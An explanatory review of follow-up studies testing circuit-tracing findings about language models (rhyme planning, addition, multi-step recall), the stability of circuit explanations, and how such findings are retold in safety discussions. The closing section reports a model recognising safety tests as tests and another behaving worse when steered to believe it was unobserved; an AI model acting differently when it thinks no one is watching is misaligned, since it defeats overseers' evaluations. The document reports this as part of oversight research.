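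| Study | Models | Poems | Criterion for planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 1 couplet | Suppressing a feature for the last word early on changes the line and removes the word | No planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 985 first lines | Rhyme features control the ending, and the rest of the line adapts to it | Ending controlled in larger models, with little adaptation |
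| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | 1,050 first lines | Steering changes the ending, and the line leads to its rhyme out of context | Present in all 23; strong newline effect in two sizes of Gemma |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70 billion | 1,200 for probes, 5 pairs for interventions | Replacing activations at the newline changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |

These studies confirm that Haiku isn't the only model to store a rhyme at the newline and use it from there. They also narrow the finding considerably, because most of the open models don't do this, and the evidence that they write towards an ending is mixed. The studies don't contradict the original claim about the rabbit couplet, but how often Haiku itself plans remains untested.

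### Addition

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Two earlier studies of other models offered competing explanations of addition, but they do not test this account.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, activates on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and promotes every number in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. Each heuristic makes many answers more likely, and the model gives the right answer because that answer gets the most combined support.

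The team found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, and it assigned 91% of the most important neurons to a rule. When it switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems was less affected. The remaining accuracy makes sense if each answer depends on several rules. However, the researchers defined the kinds of rule themselves and acknowledge that human preferences may have shaped them.

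Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number $a$ roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods $T$:

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

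On the circle with period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles, using the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

For 36 + 59, the hand moves six tenths of a turn and then nine tenths. It ends halfway round, at 5, which is the last digit of 95.

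To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation for that number with a helix fitted to the correct one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

The three accounts overlap despite their different names. The circle with period 10 holds the information Haiku's last-digit path would need, and the straight line gives the rough size. Among the heuristics, a neuron for a range of results resembles the rough-size path, and a neuron for remainders resembles the last-digit path. Part of the difference between the accounts comes from the tools. Researchers who sort neurons by the inputs that activate them will tend to find rules. A CLT has to represent a circle with a limited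 number of separate features, such as "ends in 6", so its graph will look more like a lookup table even if the model's representation is smooth.

The real disagreement is over whether the pieces form a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say they don't and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do, even though the two studies have two models in common. The experiments that switched off neurons don't settle the question, because a neuron that helps to rotate the period-10 circle may be active mainly for sums that end in, say, 3. Removing it would then hurt those sums most, which the heuristics account also predicts.

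Work on other models gives some support to the general idea behind the Haiku finding, that models handle the last digit and the rough size of a sum in different ways. No one outside Anthropic has tested the claim that Haiku computes them on separate paths and combines them at the end. A fairly direct test on an open model would be to remove only the period-10 circle. If the paths are separate, the model should then get the size of the answer about right and the last digit wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark report removing the whole helix, but this did about as much damage as removing the entire activation, so the result can't distinguish between the two paths.

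### Multi-step recall

The Dallas finding has had the largest follow-up. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 swaps on Gemma-2-2B, covering state capitals and three new kinds of question. They grouped features by recording which words activated each one in four or five short prompts about the concepts involved. For instance, a feature that was active on "is" and "the" just before "capital" went into a group called "Say (capital)". They then suppressed the groups for one answer and amplified those for another to see whether the model would switch answers.

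They had developed these rules with state capitals in mind and fixed the thresholds before the full set of runs, so the new questions are a reasonably fresh test. The results were uneven:

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 73% | 1% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 78% | 0% |
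| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 42% | 8% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 19% | 1% |

These are again best-case rates, for both the random and the labelled features. Each random set had the same number of features in the same layers as the labelled set, and came from outside all the groups related to the question. The comparison shows that not just any equally large disturbance in those layers would change the answer as intended, and that the search for a good combination and strength was not the main reason for the successes.

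In three of the four kinds of question, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they hardly ever produced the intended new one. An experimenter who measured only the fall in the original answer's probability would have concluded that the random features were the better explanation. This is a problem for suppression experiments without a control, including some of those on Haiku, and it makes the swaps much more persuasive by comparison.

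Random features tend to be unimportant, so Birardi and Paulo added a second control using the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels. In the 49 swaps meant to produce "Austin", these features succeeded at most 6 times, compared with 40 for the labelled groups. The labels therefore contain information that the influence scores don't. Birardi and Paulo also let attention respond freely during the swaps, so their results can't be explained by frozen attention, which makes some agreement automatic in the original experiments.

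Neither control shows that the model reasons in two steps. Some of the successful swaps amplified features for the answer itself, such as "Say (Austin)", and a model could respond to those without representing Texas. Swapping only the state features would test the middle step better. Patel and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they suppressed only the middle step and the correct answer became less likely. Together, the two studies are good evidence that Gemma-2-2B often uses an intermediate state when it answers such questions.

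The lower success rates for products and paintings narrow the finding, but it's hard to say by how much. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether their grouping rules, the graphs or the CLT caused the lower rates, and the model may also answer some of these questions without a middle step. Even for capitals, some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, rarely worked as targets, probably because Gemma often doesn't name their capitals correctly in the first place.

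The two models also differ on the Dallas prompt, where Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 30% and Haiku gives it 98%. A larger model could rely more on two-step reasoning because it is better at such reasoning, or more on memorised answers because it can store more of them. None of the follow-ups measured how much of the answer came through Texas and how much came straight from Dallas.

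## Whether circuit findings survive different analysis choices

The follow-up studies mostly changed the model. Another way to test a finding is to change the analysis while keeping the model and the behaviour the same. This shows how much the conclusion depends on researcher degrees of freedom.

Most research of this kind studies edge-level circuits, an older type than those in attribution graphs. The nodes of an edge-level circuit are the model's own attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections between them. To find one, researchers choose a task, alter each connection to see how much the model's answers change, and keep the connections that matter most. They don't need a replacement model and have no features to label.

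### When several explanations fit

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea by asking whether a neural network can have more than one explanation that meets all of the field's own criteria.

They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

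The team searched for explanations in two ways. They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from the two algorithms above and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. To test these neurons, they set them to the values they would have for another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted, much like the swap from Texas to California. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements of neurons.

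A perfect score on an intervention test doesn't rule out a rival explanation, even when the researchers can test every input. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one.

It's hard to know what this implies for language models, which are much larger but also must perform far more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They accept that the problem might not affect large models, but they think anyone who believes it doesn't should explain why.

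They also ask whether uniqueness matters. If you only want to predict what happens when you replace Texas with California, any explanation that predicts this correctly is enough. An auditor looking for a hidden goal needs more, because two explanations that give the same predictions for every prompt the auditor tried can still give different predictions for the next one.

### Repeating the search on new data

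Three of the same researchers later measured how much circuits change when someone repeats the search (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*). They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters on three standard tasks: the greater-than task that Goodfire used to check circuit tracing, subject-verb agreement, and indirect object identification. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

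To find a circuit, researchers usually score each connection on each prompt by replacing what it carries with what it would carry on an altered prompt. They then average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Exact scoring takes a lot of computation, so most people use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching.

In GPT-2 Small, the same connection mattered much more on some prompts than on others. The standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

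To see how this affected the circuits, the team resampled the original prompts to make 100 new sets, repeated the whole search on each, and compared the resulting circuits. They used the same overlap ratio that Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku's multilingual features, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Overlap was about 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

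Changing the method could have a much larger effect. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 10 edges and another produced one with 28. The reported overlap of 0.086 means the two circuits shared three edges. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy was not a reason to prefer either one.

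Some of the results come from circuits that matched the model poorly. On indirect object identification, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. Poor explanations can be expected to vary, so these results are weaker evidence about whether good ones do. Méloux and colleagues also point out that they counted every edge equally, which could hide a stable core of edges among others that change from one analysis to the next.

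They distinguish this instability from the problem in the XOR network. Instability may come from too few prompts or a crude approximation, and better data or methods could reduce it, but more data wouldn't help if several explanations fit perfectly. As a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, they suggest an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, compared with their own average of 0.56.

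### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A brain scan analysis tests thousands of small regions, so some will look significant by chance. The researchers left out the correction for this to show what happens without it.

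*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same Grenoble laboratory as the two studies by Méloux and colleagues, argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any method that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong. The paper cites earlier work in which saliency maps, probes, circuit searches and sparse autoencoders all produced plausible results on such networks. Of these methods, sparse autoencoders are the most similar to a CLT, and some of the features they found in untrained transformers looked interpretable.

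The paper's experiments show that correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough. The team trained probes on the activations of the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the review, and a probe can use those words even if BERT hasn't computed the sentiment.

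The paper recommends this comparison as a general test. Suppose $T_{\text{obs}}$ measures how well an explanation fits the real network, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ measure how well the same method does on $B$ randomised networks. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

is the estimated probability of doing at least this well when there is nothing to find. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

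More broadly, the team wants researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should say which questions about the model it is meant to answer, report how often it gets them wrong, and check whether a rival explanation does equally well. A small example shows why the choice of questions matters. Take a network with input $X$ and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if either part is 1:

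$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \ \text{or}\ B$$

If you delete either $A$ or $B$, the network still works, so each alone is a perfect circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. To learn more, you have to intervene on one part at a time. If you set $A$ to 0 when the input is 1, the output stays at 1, whereas it would be 0 if $A$ alone produced the output.

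The Dallas graph has a similar structure, with one path to "Austin" through Texas and another directly from Dallas. If either path is enough to produce the answer, suppressing one may change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the suppressed path doesn't matter.

In circuit tracing, feature labels are more vulnerable than the swap from Texas to California to dead-salmon errors, where a method produces plausible findings even on a random network. A random network doesn't complete the sentence with "Austin", so the swap would have no such answer to change.

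*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists on its site, is mainly a position paper, and its proposals are more modest than critics of circuit tracing might hope. Its framework is explicitly not meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. On that view, Lindsey and colleagues could publish their graphs without testing them against random networks, but anyone who wants to cite the findings as established would need to run that test.

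### A preregistered multiverse

Psychologists use multiverse analysis to measure how much a result depends on the analyst. They run every defensible combination of analysis choices and report how much the conclusion varies. *Explanation Multiplicity*, an unreviewed preprint by Ajay Pravin Mahale from August 2026, applies this method to circuit discovery. With the EU's documentation rules for high-risk AI systems in mind, Mahale asked whether two analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file compatible statements about how it works.

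He studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and took every option from published software. The options were seven objectives for scoring connections, seven ways to tamper with a connection, four ways to judge a circuit, three thresholds, two styles of prompt and five random samples of prompts. Five of the seven ways to tamper with a connection also needed one of four types of altered prompt, which made $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ versions. Multiplying the options gives 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One scoring objective crashed every time because of a software error, which left 15,840.

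In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, Mahale used a fixed program to state which layers the circuit mostly used (early, middle or late) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, because a person or a language model might have described the same circuit differently at different times.

The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If $N$ specifications produce statements and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, then

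$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five conclude that the early layers matter most, three say the late layers and two say the middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 14 agree (ten on early, three on late and one on middle) and 31 disagree. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 31/45, or 69%, even though half of the analysts gave the same answer.

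In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. Of the specifications that produced a statement, 41.1% produced the most common one, "early layers, distributed", and 28.5% produced the second most common, "late layers, sparse". The median overlap between two randomly chosen circuits was 4%.

He also proposed that such a statement is reliable enough to file if at least $1 - \alpha$ of the specifications support it, where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement a regulator would tolerate. Even with a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement would need 80% support, and it had about 40%. The simplest statement he tried, which had only two versions, reached 73%.

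#### How much of this is size?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, or almost a third of all the connections in the model. The overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.1%, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller one. Nearly one in five of the pairs in the study were of this type, so the median overlap of 4% makes the disagreement look worse than it is.

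Circuit size also makes the two most common statements easier to reconcile, though Mahale writes that they "contradict" each other. Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, which the counts imply was "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 87% of the specifications behind that statement. A model's few most important connections could be in its late layers while most of the connections with any influence are in its early ones.

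He made the fairer comparison himself. The table gives the flip rate for the circuits he found and for random circuits of the same sizes:

| What is compared | Circuits found | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Full statement, all sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Full statement, circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When neither the statement nor the comparison depends on circuit size, the flip rate is 27.1%. The circuits are then clearly more stable than random ones, so they do contain information about the model. Random circuits appear more stable in the top row only because large ones touch every part of the model and so all produce the same statement.

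However, the 27% averages two different groups. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more never disagreed with others of the same size. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate for the full statement ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size. People can only read small circuits, so the higher range is the relevant one for explanations they can follow.

No single choice caused most of the disagreement. Fixing the metric used to judge a circuit reduced disagreement most, but still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. Méloux and colleagues found instability when they resampled prompts, but they compared individual edges, while Mahale compared broad statements about layers. Individual edges can change a great deal even when the circuit's general location stays the same.

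The study is also a useful example of preregistration in interpretability. Mahale publicly recorded his analysis and decision rules before the main run, and drafted two abstracts so that he could report either outcome. He predicted, among other things, that the circuits would be no different from random ones, and he reported that this prediction failed.

Preregistration can't settle whether all the specifications deserve equal weight. About a third of the circuits that produced statements had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer about 51% of the time. If a right answer means picking the correct one of the two names in the sentence, that is little better than chance. A careful analyst would probably have rejected many of these circuits, and we don't know how much the remaining analysts would have disagreed. The study also covers only one small model and one task.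 Mahale has preregistered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when he published the preprint.

### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap also has a more optimistic interpretation. Several circuits may capture the same mechanism equally well, so two analyses can find different circuits without disagreeing about the mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a preprint from June 2026, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found evidence for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

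The team used a simple copying task. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and has to continue with the word that followed them the first time. The team divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control group. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions for each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits.

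The circuits looked specialised for word frequency. Circuits for rare words were larger in most of the models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, though, even circuits found by repeated searches within a band had an average overlap of only 0.39. A researcher comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

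The team tested this by adding edges that appeared in only one condition to those that appeared in every condition. The added edges helped with the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as with their own, depending on the model, whereas edges specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Only 1% to 2% of these supposedly specialised edges appeared in all three searches. The edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

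The team calls this "phantom specialization". They also checked that their method could detect real specialization, using small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those models, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. The main result also held on a second task, verb agreement.

Some of the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The team attributes this gap to the smaller size of the common-word circuits. Even if that is right, someone with only a common-word circuit would have an incomplete account of how the model copies rare words.

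An obvious objection to Mahale's study is that his circuits may be different routes through the same mechanism, in which case the flip rate may mostly measure which route the software happened to pick. He answers it by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same examples. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, while two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would have agreed on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.015, where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

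Mahale's answer is good but not decisive, because his pool contained many circuits that do little better than guessing, and such circuits won't make the same mistakes. By contrast, in the models above 70 million parameters, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words used to find it. But kappa also stayed low in Mahale's more accurate circuits, so weak circuits can't be the whole explanation.

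The two studies also varied different things: Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed in their main analysis and changed the wording of the prompts, while most of Mahale's specifications differed in method. Both results could easily be right, because a good method may find the same mechanism by slightly different routes when the prompts change, while a different method may find something else entirely. Mahale's finding that the sample of prompts hardly mattered fits this view.

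Circuit tracing can produce two different-looking graphs of the same mechanism, so researchers have to test whether each circuit can do what the other does. A detail that appears in only one graph may be an artifact of the search.

### What carries over to attribution graphs

These studies tested edge-level circuits in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and none measured how much conclusions from attribution graphs vary. Their numbers therefore don't transfer to attribution-graph findings about Haiku, and they don't justify claiming that 73% of those findings would flip.

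Some sources of variation in circuit findings don't apply to attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it has no sampling error from averaging over prompts. It also doesn't require an altered prompt for comparison. But variation across prompts does matter when someone generalises from the graph to other prompts.

Other choices have close counterparts:

| Choice in edge-level circuits | Counterpart in circuit tracing | What researchers have measured |
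|---|---|---|
| What counts as a part | The trained CLT, including its size, sparsity penalty and random seed | Whether single-layer transcoder features recur with a new seed |
| Threshold for keeping edges | Pruning threshold | How many nodes survive |
| How to tamper with a connection | Multiplier and range of layers | Effects at several settings, often with the largest one reported |
| How to judge a circuit | Which output to explain, and what counts as a successful intervention | Success rates under a stated rule, in a few follow-ups |
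| Program that writes the statement | Labels and supernodes, often made by hand | How many groups different methods produce |

The right-hand column mostly contains measurements of the graphs. Whether a different analysis choice would change the conclusion matters more. For example, a lower pruning threshold roughly halved the acronym graph, but we can't tell from that whether someone who saw only the smaller graph would have described a different mechanism.

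*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares attribution graphs for a concept at each layer of a model and finds that graphs for neighbouring layers have an overlap of about 0.9 from the early middle layers onwards. This is encouraging but limited evidence of stability, because we would expect neighbouring layers to be similar and the figure comes from one representative prompt per concept. It also doesn't show whether the graphs would be similar if another team trained its own replacement model.

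The CLT is probably the most important choice in the table, because everything else in the graph depends on it. In an unreviewed preprint, Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained their million-feature transcoder and found that the few features that recurred accounted for only 14% of all feature activity. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 30% of the features recurred, and they accounted for about 30% of the activity. So retraining a large transcoder might change most of what it displays on a typical token.

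These figures may overstate the problem. The matching rule was strict, and a second transcoder might divide "Texas" into different features that together serve the same function, so a supernode could be more stable than the features inside it. The figures also come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that with JumpReLU, which Anthropic's CLTs use, a substantial number of features recurred even though they didn't match single neurons. They did not repeat the experiment with CLTs.

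Such an experiment is feasible for a small model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), another preprint, describes a software library and reports using it to train a CLT with about 65,000 features per layer for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, or 136 processor-hours. Training five CLTs would take 680 processor-hours, slightly less than the 736 that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for extracting their circuits. Only Anthropic could run the same experiment on Haiku, and it would be much more expensive.

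A multiverse analysis of the Dallas question could use several CLTs, a range of pruning thresholds and a few people who label the features independently. It should track whether particular claims hold, not how much the graphs overlap, since the graphs could differ in many ways that don't matter. The path through Texas would probably survive, because teams that grouped features differently have found a similar intermediate step. But a newly trained CLT might not reproduce the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

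## How circuit-tracing findings are cited and used in safety decisions

The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" might not appear with a newly trained CLT. Anthropic's summary for the general public, released the same day as the paper by Lindsey and colleagues, leaves this shortcut out. Critics of circuit tracing complain that people repeat its hypotheses as facts and then rely on them in safety decisions. There is better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

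### Two findings, retold

One way to check the first claim is to trace findings from one document to the next. The sample here covers two findings, rhyme planning and the Dallas question, in a handful of prominent documents. It can show that qualifications disappear, but not how often this happens across the literature.

In the introductory note on its approach, the 2025 paper gives three qualifications that apply to both findings. The case studies are existence proofs, the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs describe a replacement model.

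Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains none of the three. It lists three main findings and hedges two of them. Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, and "on occasion" it makes up an argument to agree with the user. The finding about planning is stated without a hedge, as "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", although Lindsey and colleagues had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

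Anthropic's summary changed the substance of the Dallas finding as well as its tone. According to the paper, two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. According to the summary, the model puts separate facts together and isn't "regurgitating a memorized response". The summary would be right if the shortcut were an artefact of the CLT, but nobody had shown that when Anthropic published the summary.

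Anthropic did keep some general warnings in the summary: the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours. A careful reader would learn from these that the method is limited, but would have no reason to think that Haiku might improvise half its rhymes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated both findings in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that a "located within" circuit makes the "Dallas" feature trigger a "Texas" feature, and another circuit then leads to "Austin". The name "located within" suggests a general mechanism for working out where places are, which a graph of one sentence cannot establish. He also writes that circuits already let researchers see how a model "plans ahead for rhymes when writing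 poetry". He does say that Anthropic has found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expects there to be millions.

Amodei returned to the subject in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which says the circuits "orchestrate complex behavior like rhyming" and the reasoning needed to answer the Dallas question. This description is vaguer than the one in his earlier essay and leaves out the claim about planning. The table compares the main text of the four documents.

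| Document | Rhyme planning | Dallas question | "Existence proof" | One-quarter rate | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025 | The model "often" prepares endings | Two steps plus a shortcut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Claude "will plan" | Two steps, not a memorised answer | No | No | No, but warns of artefacts from the tools |
| Amodei, April 2025 | A model "plans ahead" | Two circuits in sequence | No | No | No, but says few circuits are known |
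| Amodei, 2026 | Circuits "orchestrate" rhyming | Circuits for step-by-step reasoning | No | No | No |

So the critics are right about these retellings, all three of which came from the company that did the research or from the person who runs it. Some loss of detail is inevitable, and few readers of an essay on AI policy need to know what a replacement model is. Omitting the one-quarter rate is harder to excuse, because it takes only a clause to mention and matters a great deal to anyone wondering whether the method could find a problem in a dangerous model.

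The pattern is less clear among specialists. The teams that followed up the rhyme finding in open models tested whether those models plan, and some reported that they don't. Patel, Zhang and Hu treated circuit tracing as a source of hypotheses even though their own tests mostly worked. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list *Circuit Tracing* among "recent studies that discovered circuits in large language models", though only in passing in a history section. They also question whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the failures that matter most for safety.

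The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment meant to inform governments, lists *Circuit Tracing* in its bibliography. This is the methods paper, so the entry alone doesn't show that the rhyme or Dallas finding has reached policymakers as an established fact. The report also describes techniques for understanding model outputs as unreliable and possibly misleading.

### An audit of causal language

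The three missing qualifications concern how widely a finding applies and which model it describes. An experiment may also fail to support a causal claim even in the one case studied, and Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers routinely do not address this.

Lin and Liu base their argument on what economists call identification. A causal claim is identified if it follows from the data together with certain assumptions. An intervention shows what changed, but concluding that a particular mechanism explains the change requires further assumptions, such as that the intervention didn't set off another mechanism that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu want authors to write these assumptions down, as economists usually do, so that others can challenge them.

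Lin and Liu give an example from research on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. In 2023, a team published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, found by copying activations from one run of the model into another. The team didn't state the assumptions behind its causal claim. A year later, other researchers showed that a related technique can create an illusion, in which changing one direction in a model's activations alters its behaviour as expected even though the behaviour normally depends on something else. Lin and Liu think the first team should have named this risk so that reviewers could ask about it before publication.

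#### How many papers?

The audit's size is easy to misreport because it has several parts. Lin and Liu first chose 10 papers from 2023 and 2024, which a single coder assessed. Two coders then assessed 30 papers. One author later reassessed 20 of those 30.

None of the first 10 papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None contained what Lin and Liu count as a test that could have falsified its assumptions, but three had a partial check. Five used a validation score, such as the size of an intervention's effect, as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three others did so in part. The remaining two critiqued validation methods.

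Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, and they call this finding robust. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Abstracts rarely show whether a paper has such a section, so the coders were almost certain to find none. Only the first 10 papers provide real evidence. Even if they had been a random sample, which they weren't, finding none in 10 would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having an assumptions section.

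The other results from the larger sample are also rough. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders' agreement beyond chance on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this to mean that papers state their assumptions too vaguely to recognise, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts were the wrong place to look.

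#### The proposed disclosure

Lin and Liu would require five things of any paper that makes a causal claim. They don't apply their proposal to circuit tracing, but the Dallas finding shows what it would involve:

| Requirement | What it could mean for the Dallas finding |
|---|---|
| State in the abstract whether the claim is causal | "Features for Texas help to cause Haiku's answer" |
| Name the identification strategy | Replace one state's features with another's and see whether the capital changes |
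| List the assumptions in their own section | The features stand for the state and not directly for its capital; pushing them hard doesn't open a path that is normally inactive |
| For each assumption, test it, show how much depends on it, or say what would count against it | Repeat the swap with weaker multipliers and with random features |
| Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails | If a strong push opens a new path, the swap shows that these features can control the answer, but not that they normally do |

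None of this needs a new experiment as large as the original, and most of it requires only writing. The last row would have been the most useful to readers, because it separates what the swap shows from what Anthropic claimed in its summary.

The ten papers in the main audit don't include the 2025 circuit-tracing papers. The most similar is a 2024 study of single-layer transcoders, which the audit credited with a partial discussion of its assumptions. Lindsey and colleagues would probably get at least that much credit. They explain that some intervention effects agree with the graph automatically, and they name two ways later effects could contradict it. This describes fairly well what their experiments can and can't test, but it appears in a note on methods rather than alongside each finding.

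Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that interpretability is too young for formal rules. They reply that they are only asking authors to state what their own experiments already assume, not imposing a particular theory of causation. They also exempt papers that make no causal claims, but a researcher could avoid the rule by calling a study descriptive while still writing that a model "plans" or "uses" something, words that imply causation.

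Calling a case study an existence proof limits how far the finding extends, but the claim that a mechanism operates on one prompt is still causal. It depends on the same assumptions about the intervention as a claim about a thousand prompts would. The case studies are mostly modest about their scope, but defending them as exploration still requires an argument for their causal claims.

### Interpretability before a release

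The critics also complain that safety decisions rest on findings like these. Anthropic uses interpretability before it releases models. In his 2026 essay, Amodei writes that it has begun to use mechanistic techniques in "audits" of new models. The auditors look for signs of deception, scheming, power-seeking, or a tendency to behave differently during tests. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each release, a document often hundreds of pages long that describes the model's behaviour and possible risks.

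But mechanistic interpretability covers many techniques, and Amodei doesn't name attribution graphs among those used in the audits. The most specific result he describes can be obtained without such graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. In a separate experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse.

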